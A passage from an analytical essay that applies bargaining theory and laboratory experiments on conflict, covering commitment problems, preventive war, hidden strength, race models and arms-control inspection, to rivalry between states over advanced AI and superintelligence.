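In a second experiment, the loser of a coin toss could still fight. Kimbrough, Rubin and colleagues (*Commitment Problems in Conflict Resolution*, 2013) put 198 students into equally matched pairs competing for 100 francs. A player who lost the toss could expect 25 francs from fighting and nothing from accepting the result, so anyone interested only in money should always have fought. The researchers imposed the toss on some pairs, offered it free to others, and offered it to the rest for 5 francs a player. They reported results for rounds 5 to 29 of 30.

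| How the pair came to toss the coin | Rounds in which they tossed it | Losers who accepted the result | Rounds without a fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| The experimenters imposed it | 100% | 58% | 54% |
| Both players chose it, free | 71% | 61% | 41% |
| Both players chose it and paid 5 francs each | 26% | 78% | 20% |

In every version, more than half of the players who lost the coin toss gave up a profitable fight. They were most likely to do so when both players had paid for the toss, perhaps because paying showed that a player intended to cooperate. But the fee also deterred so many pairs from using the coin that fights became more common overall. Five of the pairs that never paid for a toss still earned more than 90 francs a round between them by spending very little on their contests.

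These results probably overstate how well an unenforced draw would work between AI rivals. Each student faced the same partner for all 30 rounds, so a player who accepted a loss could hope to win a later toss and have the partner accept that result. Repeated tosses of a fair coin are close to taking turns. Rivals drawing lots for a single decisive system would have no later round in which the winner could reciprocate.

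Kimbrough and Sheremeta (2013), in *Side-Payments and the Costs of Conflict*, changed players' partners every round, so their experiment more closely resembles a one-off dispute. The prize was worth 60. When players could not make offers, they spent an average of 29.3 each, leaving each pair with only 1.4 of the 60. In another version, one player could offer the other a payment to stay out of the contest, and an accepted offer was binding. In theory, an offer of 15 should have been enough. The average offer was 26.2, yet players rejected about a third of the offers and avoided a fight only 68% of the time, so enforcement alone did not always produce a settlement. The rejected offers averaged 23.3, far more than players typically earned by fighting. Some players may have enjoyed winning for its own sake, and others may have resented a division they thought unfair.

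When the recipient could take the payment and fight anyway, pairs avoided a fight only 14% of the time. Players still made offers in 68.5% of rounds, although theory predicts they would offer nothing. Even when the payments failed to prevent a fight, they reduced average spending in it to 24 each. Pairs kept 18.7 of the 60 on average, compared with 42.8 when acceptance was binding.

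## The view that shifting power and first strikes break agreements

The players' strength did not change during those experiments, but real rivals grow at different speeds. A side that expects to weaken may attack even if it knows exactly how strong its rival is and the prize can be divided in any way. Powell recounts that Hitler told a conference in November 1937 that Germany's relative military strength would peak in 1943–45 and that he was resolved to act by then.

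### Why a weakening side attacks

Suppose B is weaker than A today but will be stronger next year. B wants to avoid a war while it is weak, so it offers A a generous share of the prize for years to come. But A can foresee that B will be able to demand better terms next year and that nothing will stop it from doing so. If the part of the offer that A can rely on is worth less to A than fighting now, A launches a preventive attack.

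Powell turned this reasoning into a general condition. Let the prize yield benefits worth 1 every year, with each year's delay multiplying their value today by δ. All the benefits together are then worth V = 1/(1 − δ). Let wA and wB be what A and B can each expect from fighting now, and wB′ what B could expect from fighting next year. B can give A all of this year's benefits. It can also promise A some of the later ones, but not so many that B itself would do better by fighting next year. The most B can credibly offer is therefore 1 + δ(V − wB′), and A attacks if wA is larger than that. Since 1 + δV equals V, rearranging gives

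δwB′ − wB > V − (wA + wB)

The left side is the growth in B's power over one year, measured by what B could get from fighting. The right side is the surplus from peace, which is the total to be shared minus what the two rivals could expect from a war. Bargaining fails when this growth exceeds the surplus. If fighting destroys a fraction d of the prize and both rivals are very patient, the condition simplifies to Δ(1 − d) > d, where Δ is the rise in B's chance of winning.

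In the worked example, A has a 0.6 chance of winning, B has 0.4, and d is 0.2. If δ is 0.95, V is 20, and A expects 0.6 × 0.8 × 20 = 9.6 from attacking now. Suppose B's chance will rise by 0.3 next year, to 0.7. B could then expect 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 of each year's benefits from a fight and will accept no less, which leaves A with at most 0.44. Even if B gives A everything this year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.95 × 0.44 × 20 = 9.36 to A, so A attacks. If B's chance will rise by only 0.2, A can keep up to 0.52 a year. Waiting can then yield 1 + 0.95 × 0.52 × 20 = 10.88, and peace holds. A attacks if the rise is more than about 0.28, or 0.25 if both sides are very patient.

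When Δ is 0.3, B would have needed only another 0.24 this year to prevent a war that destroys 4. B will have plenty to give later, but it cannot hand over next year's benefits today. Powell points out that a loan or foreign aid could ease this problem by letting B give more while it is still weak.

These figures assume that, in later years, A can hold B to the least it will accept and keep everything the two save by not fighting. If B can hold A to its minimum instead, A has much less reason to wait:

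| Rise in B's chance of winning | A's payoff from attacking now | Most A can get by waiting, if A keeps the later savings | Most A can get by waiting, if B keeps them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 9.6 | 13.62 | 9.82 |
| 0.1 | 9.6 | 12.40 | 8.60 |
| 0.2 | 9.6 | 10.88 | 7.08 |
| 0.3 | 9.6 | 9.36 | 5.56 |

In the last column, a rise of less than 0.04 is enough to start a war. Powell's condition covers shifts so large that no bargaining procedure could keep the peace. Smaller shifts can still cause war if the rising side will be able to dictate terms.

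### Patience and a laboratory test

If A were less patient, it would tolerate a bigger shift. With δ at 0.8, the dividing line would move from 0.28 to 0.41, because A would care less about losses in later years. When power is shifting, a longer future gives the weakening side more to lose by waiting. This differs from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating but both do better if neither cheats, and in which players have more reason to cooperate if they expect to meet again.

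Tingley's *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011) reported a laboratory test of this prediction. One student proposed how to divide a prize worth 1, and another, the responder, accepted or rejected the offer. A rejection cost each of them 0.2 and triggered a lottery, whose winner took the whole prize in that round and every later one. The proposer had a 30% chance of winning this lottery in the first round and a 70% chance from the second round on, so the responder was the side losing power. After each round, pairs had a 70% chance of continuing in one group of 36 students and a 30% chance in another group of 36.

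With a 70% chance of continuing, a responder could expect about 2.13 from rejecting the first offer. Accepting would bring at most 1.56, even if the proposer gave away the entire first prize, so responders should have rejected everything. With a 30% chance, they should have accepted any offer of at least 0.73. The students played a full set of games twice. In the second set, they rejected these proportions of first-round offers:

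| Size of the offer | 70% chance of continuing | 30% chance of continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 63% | 51% |
| At least 0.5 | 61% | 45% |
| At least 0.7 | 61% | 35% |

The difference is in the predicted direction but much smaller than predicted. It is clearest for generous offers, where the theory predicts the sharpest contrast. Over all offers, chance could explain the difference, and in the first set of games the two groups rejected almost the same proportion of offers. Many rejections in the 30% group were probably responses to stingy offers, since proposers there offered an average of 0.63 in the second set. Tingley varied only the chance of continuing, so the experiment does not show how people respond to larger or smaller shifts in power.

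### Striking first

Power can also shift without either side growing. Suppose A wins with probability p + f if it attacks first and p − f if B does. With fixed costs of war cA and cB, A will accept no less than a share of p + f − cA, and B will let A have no more than p − f + cB. No share satisfies both sides if 2f is greater than cA + cB. This is Fearon's condition, under which the gain from moving first exceeds the combined costs of war and tempts each side to attack pre-emptively.

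If war destroys a fraction d of the prize, the condition becomes 2f(1 − d) > d. If f is 0.15 in the example, A expects 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 from striking first, and B expects 0.55 × 0.8 = 0.44. These add up to 1.04, more than the prize is worth. If f is 0.1 instead, they expect 0.56 and 0.40, and any share for A between 0.56 and 0.60 would keep both from attacking.

Powell sees the same mechanism here as in preventive war. By negotiating instead of attacking, A gives B the chance to strike first. A's chance of winning drops at once from p + f to p − f, a power shift of 2f. Substituting 2f for Δ in the condition for patient rivals gives the first-strike condition. Even when f is 0.15, a war leaves the two sides with only 0.8 to share, so both could gain from a settlement if each could bind itself not to strike.

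A long-term decline gives only the weakening side a reason to attack, while a first-strike advantage gives both sides a reason at the same time, even if they are evenly matched. A first-strike advantage is also easier to change. Two AI rivals who each feared a surprise attack on a datacentre could reduce f by keeping backups and spreading their computing over several sites, which would make a first strike less useful.

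In *The Armed Peace*, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) argue that a large, sudden shift in power is not enough by itself to cause war. A side that could win an advantage through a surprise attack may still hold back if it expects a long and expensive war in return. But after such an attack, both sides want to settle as soon as they can, so the victim cannot credibly threaten to fight long enough to deter the attack.

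### When the prize is also a source of strength

In Fearon's 1996 model, rivals bargain over the source of their own strength, and small concessions can keep the peace. His main example was territory, but he suggested that firms might face the same problem when they bargain over market shares by threatening a price war, if a larger share helps a firm win that war.

Advanced AI fits this description closely. A capable system could help its holder design weapons, break into a rival's computers and build the next system. The chips needed to train it are valuable for the same reasons, so a side that conceded either the system or the chips would weaken itself.

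In Fearon's model, one state announces a new division of the territory in each period, and the other either accepts it or goes to war. The odds of winning a war depend on the territory each state held in the previous period, because a state needs time to turn new land into military power. A state that accepts loses some territory and some future strength, but keeps the rest in peace for another period.

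Suppose each side starts with half of the territory, and a side's chance of winning a war equals the share it holds. The whole territory is worth 20, as in the earlier example, and a war would do 4 worth of damage to the threatened side. If territory had no effect on power, the demanding state could raise its share from 0.5 to 0.7 in one step and would then stop. Because territory does affect power, the other state resists much harder, and the demanding state can take only 0.01 a year. But it can keep taking that much every year, so after about fifty years it holds all the territory without having fought a war.

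Small concessions may therefore keep the peace without preserving the weaker side. If a small advantage in territory brings a large advantage in war, the state that starts with more territory gradually absorbs the other. If the military advantage is also small, concessions slow down and the two states approach a stable, roughly equal division. AI would be more like the first case if a small lead in capability made it easier to gain a larger one. The weaker government might still prefer slow decline to war, even if it expected to end up irrelevant.

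A river can upset this peace in the same way as a mountain pass. Fearon gives the example of two states with capitals at opposite ends of a territory and a river halfway between them. Each can defend its own bank, but a state that crosses the river can quickly conquer the rest. A state that gives up a strip of land on its own bank therefore loses its ability to defend the rest of its territory. It may prefer war because it can't trust its rival to stop at the strip, even though the rival would gladly commit to stopping there if it could.

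Concessions that can only be made in steps of a fixed size can cause the same problem. Fearon found that if both sides care enough about the future, a state will fight rather than make even the smallest available concession, because the concession would permanently weaken it. This leads to war only when one side expects to do better by fighting than by accepting the current division. In his examples, neither side expects this when their holdings are roughly equal or extremely unequal, so the risk of war arises when the imbalance is moderate.

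Powell thinks this result makes war seem too easy to trigger. In Fearon's model, war has a fixed cost, which becomes negligible relative to an endless stream of benefits as the players grow more patient. Powell instead made the cost a fixed fraction of the benefits. A jump of any size can still cause war if the side making demands has all the bargaining power. The threshold of d/(1 − d) applies only if the side making concessions has that power, and he considers jumps that large less plausible.

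Between AI rivals, a small concession could cause a large shift in power. If a certain number of chips were just enough to train a system that could automate AI research, letting a rival have the last small batch it needed would shift power far more than the same number of chips would at other times.

### The argument for a war over superintelligence

People who fear a war over superintelligence expect an extreme version of this shift. A country that breaks a treaty today can expect less trade and military cooperation from other countries. The first country to build superintelligence might escape even this weak restraint. It could outgrow the rest of the world, invent weapons nobody else could match, or find a way to destroy its rivals' nuclear forces before they could retaliate. Nobody could then hold it to its earlier promises, and other countries would depend on its goodwill for their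 independence.

On this view, rivals object to another country's having superintelligence only because that country can't guarantee that it would leave them alone and share the new wealth. If it could, they would much prefer that to risking a nuclear war. Without such a guarantee, they have a self-interested reason to attack while they still can. Hendrycks and colleagues make essentially this argument.

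In the worked example, a decisive strategic advantage would raise B's chance of winning from 0.4 to 1. If a war would still destroy a fifth of the prize, waiting would be worth at most 4.8 to A. If B could then win without any loss, A could count on nothing after the first year, and waiting would be worth 1. Attacking now is worth 9.6, so A attacks in both cases.

### Slow, uncertain and costly shifts

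A slower shift in power can make waiting better for A than attacking, which is worth 9.6. If B's chance of winning rises by 0.3 in a single year, waiting is worth at most 9.36, so A attacks. If the same rise takes place in two equal steps, waiting can be worth 9.89, because B is then weak enough to credibly offer A everything for two years. Postponing the single jump would not help, since A would face the same choice in the year before it happened.

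The "year" in these examples stands for the time the two sides need to agree on new terms. Leventoğlu and Slantchev stress that a shift causes war only if it is complete before the rivals can adjust to it. Diplomats may take years to negotiate a treaty, and an AI developer might greatly improve its systems in that time. Progress that looks gradual to engineers could therefore still be too fast for the rivals to adjust to.

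Uncertainty also gives A a reason to wait. Bismarck once said that no government that thought war inevitable would leave the choice of moment to its enemy. According to Tingley, he later grew more cautious and came to say that "preventive war is like suicide for fear of death". In the same model, suppose that B will either gain a decisive advantage next year, leaving A with nothing, or never gain one. If A would keep the savings from peace when B never gains the advantage, A attacks only if it puts the chance that B will gain it above 33%. If B would keep those savings, the threshold falls to 6%.

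Some of those who fear such a war think that a country developing superintelligence on its own would more likely than not gain a decisive advantage. Anyone who accepts that estimate would need other reasons to expect A to hold back. The most obvious is that the war might destroy much more than a fifth of the prize:

| Fraction of the prize that war destroys | Smallest sudden rise in B's chance of winning that makes A attack | Chance of losing everything above which A attacks |
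|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.08 | 12% |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 33% |
| 0.5 | No rise is large enough | 67% |

The table assumes that A gets everything peace saves from destruction. If war would destroy half the prize, A prefers to wait even if B is certain to win any later war, because B would still rather leave A half of the prize than fight for it. But if A thinks B will be able to take everything without losing anything itself, the destruction from a war today does much less to deter A from attacking, as the last column shows. The argument for attacking therefore depends heavily on whether the winner of the AI race would still have something to fear from a war. A country that could suffer nuclear retaliation would still have to bargain, however good its AI was.

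The threshold is lower for attacks that bring the attacker small losses. If A could wreck B's training run by sabotage while losing little, the first row might apply. However, the model assumes that a fight is final and the winner keeps the prize forever. Sabotage might delay B by only a few months, after which A would face the same decision again. Even full-scale wars often settle less than the model assumes. Leventoğlu and Slantchev count 104 wars between states from 1816 to 1991, of which 67 ended short of total military victory.

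Powell doubts how often the condition holds, since it requires a shift in power larger than everything the two sides would save by not fighting. Rivals can usually respond to a shift by spending more on arms, which should keep most shifts smaller than that. The best statistical support he cites comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose office soon are more likely to adopt rules that make their policies hard to reverse. A change of a few legislative seats can transfer a great deal of power under such rules, so he considers this evidence of limited relevance where institutions are weak. Evidence on war is thinner. Fearon and Laitin examined 30 randomly chosen civil wars and found that changes in foreign support for one side often coincided with the end of the fighting. This suggests that outsiders can shift power quickly, but it does not directly test why wars start.

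In at least one prominent case, an expected shift in power did not lead to preventive war. President Eisenhower appears to have considered attacking the Soviet Union before it acquired a large nuclear force. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, he worried that the cost of deterring the Soviets indefinitely would drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He did not attack, and the Soviet Union built its arsenal.

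### Bargaining over the shift itself

Rivals may be able to negotiate over how fast power shifts as well as over the prize. Tingley cites Chadefaux (2009), who shows that this can remove the commitment problem. In the example, B could agree to limit its rise in strength to 0.2 instead of 0.3. It would then expect at least 9.12 from the years after the shift, compared with 6.4 from a war now, so it would gain by giving up some of its future power. An AI developer might do the same by training a smaller system or by letting its rival catch up first. This works better than a promise to be generous later because A can see the restraint before its own advantage disappears, provided that B cannot secretly resume its growth.

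The declining side can also slow the shift in power without its rival's consent. *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?* (Liu and Wen, 2021) cites Schram (2021), in which a declining power uses low-level conflict to hold back a rising one and so avoids a larger war. Sabotaging a rival's training runs could serve the same purpose, but it would destroy some value and might provoke a larger war.

Liu and Wen propose that the rising side make itself less worth attacking. They study trade wars and suppose that the rising country keeps barriers that reduce the value of its market. If the declining country starts a trade war, the barriers stay permanently, so it gains less from winning. If it waits, the rising country removes them once power has shifted. Suppose, in the running example, that such a barrier halves the value of the prize. A's payoff from attacking falls from 9.6 to 4.8. Waiting would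 give A half a year's benefits (0.5) now and 8.36 later, a total of 8.86, so A waits even though B's chance of winning will rise by 0.3.

They apply the model to trade between the United States and China. They argue that before China joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, trade barriers kept the Chinese market too small to justify a preventive trade war. Removing those barriers increased trade and sped up the shift in economic power, which gave the United States more reason to start a trade war in 2018. This sequence fits the model, but a single case cannot rule out other causes, such as changes in American domestic politics. The model also works only if the attacker cannot obtain the unrealized value for itself. Leaving an AI system untrained would not protect a rising power if the winner of a war could seize the chips and train the system itself.

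## The view that hidden information breaks agreements

In most of the examples so far, A and B have agreed about who would probably win a fight, but rivals in AI may not. Suppose B can count A's chips but doesn't know whether A has found a way to train a system with far less computing power than B needs. A's chance of winning is 0.8 if it has found one and 0.4 if it hasn't. A knows which is true, and B thinks the two are equally likely.

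### Gambling on a low offer

If fighting destroys a fifth of the prize, a weak A expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from a fight and a strong A expects 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Suppose B makes one offer, which A can accept or answer with war. An offer of 0.64 satisfies both types of A and leaves B with 0.36. An offer of 0.32 satisfies only a weak A. B then keeps 0.68 if A is weak, but a strong A fights, and B expects 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The low offer gives B 0.42 on average, which is more than 0.36, so B makes it and war follows half the time.

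A smaller offer leaves B with more if A accepts but makes war more likely, which political scientists call the risk-return trade-off. B is acting rationally in taking the risk. Compared with making the safe offer, B gains 0.32 if A is weak and loses 0.2 if A is strong.

When the two possibilities are equally likely, B gambles if the gap between the two values of p, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. This is the condition for preventive war between patient rivals, with uncertainty about A's present strength in place of the power shift Δ. In the example, any gap wider than 0.25 is enough. More destructive fights make B more cautious:

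| Fraction of the prize that fighting destroys | B's payoff from the safe offer | B's average payoff from the low offer | B plays safe if the chance that A is strong is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 62% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 29% |

### Why A cannot simply announce its strength

A strong A would like B to know that it is strong, since B would then offer 0.64 and avoid a war. But a weak A would also like to be offered 0.64, so it would claim to be strong too, and B has no reason to believe either.

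Letting A name the terms doesn't remove the problem. If B knew A's strength, a weak A could demand up to 0.52 and a strong A up to 0.84. If B accepted every demand for 0.84, a weak A would make that demand too. B can deter this bluff by refusing the high demand at least 62% of the time, which leaves a weak A no better off bluffing than asking for 0.52. If this works, only a strong A demands 0.84, so every war that follows is against a rival that told the truth.

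If A could prove its strength without losing anything, a strong A would do so, and B could treat silence as a sign of weakness. But proving strength can reduce it. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) cites work by Slantchev and by David Lindsey showing that a state may conceal its strength, even if this leads to war, because its opponent would otherwise take countermeasures. Suppose A's advantage is a flaw it has found in B's computer networks. If A shows B the flaw, B repairs it, and A's chance of winning drops from 0.8 to 0.4. A's expected payoff from fighting then falls from 0.64 to 0.32, so A prefers to keep the flaw secret and fight. An AI developer that proved its lead by revealing a training shortcut would likewise give its rivals the shortcut.

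Bluffing can also provoke the competition it was meant to prevent. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) describes how the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev boasted in 1957 that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". He hoped to convince the United States that it was too far behind to compete. The US Air Force came to believe the Soviet Union was far ahead, but the United States responded by building missiles quickly. The United States had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4 when it discovered the truth in 1961, and more than a thousand by 1965.

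### Drawing lots when the odds are secret

Hidden strength also complicates a costless lottery over an indivisible prize, even if someone can enforce the result. The lottery is supposed to give each rival the same chance of winning as a fight would, but only A knows those chances. If the rivals set the odds by asking A how strong it is, A will claim a 0.8 chance of winning even if its true chance is lower.

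In the example, A and B could still agree on a draw. A strong A insists on at least a 64% chance of the prize. B puts A's average chance of winning a fight at 0.6, so B expects 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 from fighting and can concede up to 68%. A draw that gives A a 66% chance would therefore satisfy both sides, whether A is strong or weak. B has to accept that a weak A would get about twice what it could expect from fighting. If fighting destroys only a twentieth of the prize, a strong A insists on 76% and B will concede no more than 62%, so no draw would satisfy both.

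If both sides have secrets, their estimates of their own chances of winning can again add up to too much for any lottery to satisfy both. This can happen even when each side's true chance is 50%, because each side knows about its own hidden advantage but not its rival's.

### What no bargaining procedure can fix

B's gamble in the first example depends on its power to make a final offer, so a different procedure might have kept the peace. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) asked whether any procedure could guarantee peace, and looked for results that hold for every possible sequence of offers and replies. They showed that, under fairly weak conditions, no crisis bargaining game in which agreements are voluntary can reduce the chance of a costly war to zero. One condition concerns the cost of war, and Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result as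 showing that peace can be certain only if the two sides' combined cost is large enough.

In the example, a procedure that never leads to war must give a weak A and a strong A the same share, because otherwise the one with the smaller share would imitate the other. That share must be at least 0.8(1 − d) to satisfy a strong A. B, which has learned nothing about A, needs at least 0.4(1 − d). Both can be satisfied only if 1.2(1 − d) is no more than 1, which means fighting must destroy at least a sixth of the prize. If fighting destroys less than that, no procedure that leaves both sides free to fight can guarantee peace. At d = 0.2, a share for A between 0.64 and 0.68 would keep the peace if B could not hold out for more.

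Fey and Ramsay also found that uncertainty about a rival's strength is a much more serious obstacle to agreement than uncertainty about its cost of war. If both sides know p and only their costs are hidden, they can give A a share of p, and each side does better than it would by fighting, whatever its costs. If the prize is indivisible, a lottery that A wins with probability p has the same effect. If p is hidden, the rivals have no shared figure on which to base the split or the lottery. A government that is unsure how much its rival fears war is therefore in a better position than one that is unsure what its rival's best AI system can do, although the first government might still gamble on a low offer.

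*Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) gives another impossibility result, this one for bargaining with side payments. A seller and a buyer bargain over a single object. Each knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other, and the two values are independent. In general, no voluntary procedure can ensure that the object always goes to whichever side values it more, unless an outsider adds money.

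Suppose A holds the right to carry out a training run and B might buy it. The right is worth either 0 or 0.8 to A and either 0.2 or 1 to B, with all four combinations equally likely. A sale would benefit both sides in three of the four cases, and the average gain over all four is 0.35. But an A that values the right at 0 can pretend to value it at 0.8. It would then sell half the time, for at least 0.8, and so expect at least 0.4. A procedure must therefore offer this A at least 0.4 to make honesty worthwhile. For the same reason, it must offer at least 0.4 to a B that values the right at 1. A and B each have these values half the time, so together they must receive at least 0.4 on average, which is more than trade produces. Either somebody else contributes at least 0.05, or some worthwhile sales don't happen.

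The result depends on uncertainty about who values the object more. If everyone knew that the right was worth at most 0.4 to A and at least 0.6 to B, a fixed price of 0.5 would always work. Rivals who both want the lead in AI probably are uncertain in this way. The theorem doesn't cover war, since a seller in a market doesn't have to worry that the buyer will take the object by force. But it weakens the assumption that an indivisible prize can always go to one side in return for compensation, even where a court would enforce the deal.

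### An experiment on information and commitment

We cannot tell from these results how often hidden information leads to conflict compared with shifting power. Historical records are a poor guide because researchers can rarely tell what each government privately knew. In *Rationalist Experiments on War* (2015), the political scientist Kai Quek therefore used laboratory experiments to compare bargaining with and without a commitment problem. Quek also varied whether players had private information while power was shifting between them.

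In Quek's experiment, the commitment problem sharply increased the rate of conflict. Adding private information when power was already shifting made no statistically significant difference to that rate. Quek then examined Japan's decisions before the Pacific War to see whether the experimental result was realistic, and found that the case was consistent with it.

This is some evidence that the commitment problem matters more, but it doesn't show that private information is harmless. Players who already expect their rival to turn on them may fight regardless of what they know about it, so secrecy would do little to make fighting more likely. Hidden strength could have a larger effect between rivals whose relative power is stable. The lack of a significant difference also doesn't rule out a small effect.

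### What rivals can see of each other's AI

Some of what makes a country strong in AI is easy to observe. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would be very hard to keep secret. With today's methods, it would need enormous data centres, and other states could use their own satellites to watch them being built. They could also track the project's energy use, suppliers and researchers' movements.

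These signs show how much computing power a rival has, but not how well the rival uses it. A satellite cannot photograph an algorithm or an unreleased model. Identical data centres could therefore mean very different chances of winning, as in the example where A has either a 40% or an 80% chance. Counting chips gives a good estimate of p if the best developers all use similar methods, but the estimate could be badly wrong if one discovery can give its owner a large lead.

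Computing may also become harder to observe. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that better algorithms might greatly shrink the training run needed for superintelligence, or that developers might learn to spread the run over many smaller sites. Either would make it harder to tell a dangerous project from ordinary commercial work.

Spies can discover some of what satellites miss. Katzke and Futerman note that even the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, leaked important information to the Soviet Union. But they think tighter security could lead rivals to attack a project, because rivals who can't steal its results may lose a way to keep pace and decide to stop it by force.

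Rivals are likely to care most about how close a project is to completion. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a model by Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe (2016) in which a strong state receives imperfect intelligence about a weapons programme. The estimated time to completion predicted preventive war better than the existence of the programme did. For AI, that estimate would depend heavily on unreleased models and research results, which outsiders see least.

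*A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), an online essay about negotiations conducted by AI systems themselves, assumes that the AIs have no private information. According to the essay, such information probably exists but probably wouldn't change which measures are most promising for preventing conflict. In the essay's model, an AI might deliberately avoid learning what its rival has committed to, so that the rival has nothing to gain by committing first to a high demand. However, both AIs might do this and then discover that their demands are incompatible.

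### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

In a race, openness can make rivals less safe, even though secrecy can also cause a fight. Emery-Xu and colleagues use a model to show when this happens. The Centre for the Governance of AI published an early draft of it in 2022.

Two states compete to build a powerful technology that could cause a disaster for both. Each state starts with some level of capability and chooses how much of it to give up for safety, from 0 to 1. Its performance in the race falls by the same amount. The winner then uses the technology, which works safely with a probability equal to the amount the winner gave up. If it works safely, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − η, where η measures enmity, or how much a state minds losing. A disaster leaves both with 0.

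The chance of winning depends on the difference in performance and on a number m that measures how decisive the race is. When m is 0, each state has a 50% chance of winning. When m is 6, a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance. When m is extremely large, the state with even slightly better performance always wins. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting safety does more to improve a state's chances.

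Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three situations: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or both capabilities are public. The first is never riskier than the second, because a state that doesn't know its own capability can't tell whether cutting corners on safety would help. It is also the least realistic of the three. When states know only their own capability, the weaker ones take the most risks because they expect to be behind. When capabilities are public, states with similar capabilities sacrifice safety to get ahead, while states with very different capabilities have little reason to race hard.

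In a fully decisive race with enmity at 0.9, disaster becomes more likely as the leader's advantage in capability shrinks. A leader with an advantage of 0.9 or more can choose complete safety. The chance of disaster is 50% at an advantage of 0.45 and 90% at 0.09.

Whether openness helps overall depends on how often such close races occur and how decisive they are. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' illustration, public information is safer than private information until m reaches about 6, and riskier above that. If capabilities range from 0 to 3, their formulas for a fully decisive race with enmity at 0.9 give a 27% chance of disaster when capabilities are public and 13% when they are private.

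Decisiveness may rise as scientists become surer of how to build a technology. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results on nuclear fission. By 1942, the American and British governments were much more confident that a bomb could be built, and secrecy and spending increased. AI would resemble the later stage if more computing reliably produced a better system, and the earlier stage if progress depended on unpredictable discoveries.

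They also match their predictions to four historical cases. The space race is their example of a close public contest, because the Soviet launch of Sputnik showed the United States that it was narrowly behind. South Africa's secret nuclear programme is their example of concealment avoiding a race. The country had assembled a weapon by 1979 and built five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to respond in kind. These cases illustrate the theory but hardly test it, because the researchers chose one to fit each combination of openness and closeness.

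The rivals in the model also cannot settle. Emery-Xu and colleagues think it makes little sense to treat such a race as bargaining over shares, because the winner's reward could be so large. But d, the value that racing destroys, includes the chance of disaster. Two states that know they are nearly level may therefore face the most dangerous race and also have the most to gain from avoiding it. Whether public information makes them safer then depends on whether they can make an agreement both will keep.

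### Why a state might refuse inspection

To keep such an agreement, each side has to be able to check on the other. Coe and Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that the state becomes easier to attack.

In their model, A watches for cheating and B could build a weapon in secret. Suppose the whole prize is worth 20, as in the earlier examples, and an agreement saves the two sides 4, all of which A offers to B as a reward for complying. A successful secret project would be worth 10 more to B than having the agreement collapse. If the project costs very little and has a 10% chance of succeeding before the next check, B's expected gain from it is 1, before counting the possible loss of the reward. B would lose the reward of 4 if a check caught the project or if the project succeeded, since everyone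 would then know about it. Cheating stops being worthwhile once each check has at least a 17% chance of catching an unfinished project. If the project were twice as likely to succeed before the next check, that chance would need to be at least 38%.

Monitoring therefore doesn't have to be perfect, and Coe and Vaynman show that if it revealed only whether a side was cheating, the rivals could always make a deal. They also discuss an argument by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) that war to prevent a rival from arming requires secrecy, because if A could see B start to arm, A could threaten a punishment that was certain to follow, and B would never start.

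However, inspectors would see more than whether B is cheating. Suppose a thorough inspection would also show A how to get past B's defences, raising A's chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.9. The share of the prize A could expect from fighting would then rise from 0.48 to 0.72, and B's would fall from 0.32 to 0.08. A may promise not to use what it learns, but it can't bind itself to keep that promise. B therefore keeps the inspectors out, and A can't tell whether B is cheating.

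Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States was then trying to overthrow Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that concealed the weapons programmes also handled his personal security. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving that Iraq had disarmed and protecting Saddam. This is a strong claim, since the war may have had other causes, but recordings of Saddam's meetings do show officials worrying about what inspections would reveal.

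Their other cases suggest that the kind of weapon matters. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see. They failed to limit aircraft, because civilian factories could quickly switch to making bombers. Britain opposed inspections of its forces partly because inspectors would have seen how few supplies it had.

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way around the problem for intermediate-range missiles. The Americans had first proposed inspections of any site at any time, but realised they could not accept such inspections themselves. The eventual treaty allowed monitoring at a missile factory with a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

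AI looks more like aircraft than warships in how hard it would be to verify limits on it. Coe and Vaynman expect limits to be harder to verify for weapons that are small, quick to produce or similar to civilian products, and they give cyber weapons as an example. Katzke and Futerman accept that this difficulty probably rules out arms control for AI in general, since military and commercial systems are almost indistinguishable and many organisations will use both.

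But they think a ban on building superintelligence could avoid the problem. A superintelligence project would stand out because it would need the largest data centres, and no part of the economy would yet depend on its product. Rivals could see the buildings without entering them, so monitoring would reveal nothing they didn't already know. States could protect military secrets by keeping the computers that run military AI away from those used for large training runs. Katzke and Futerman also argue that states would tolerate some exposure and imperfect checks, because avoiding a race would benefit them so much that each would hold back if it trusted the other to do so.

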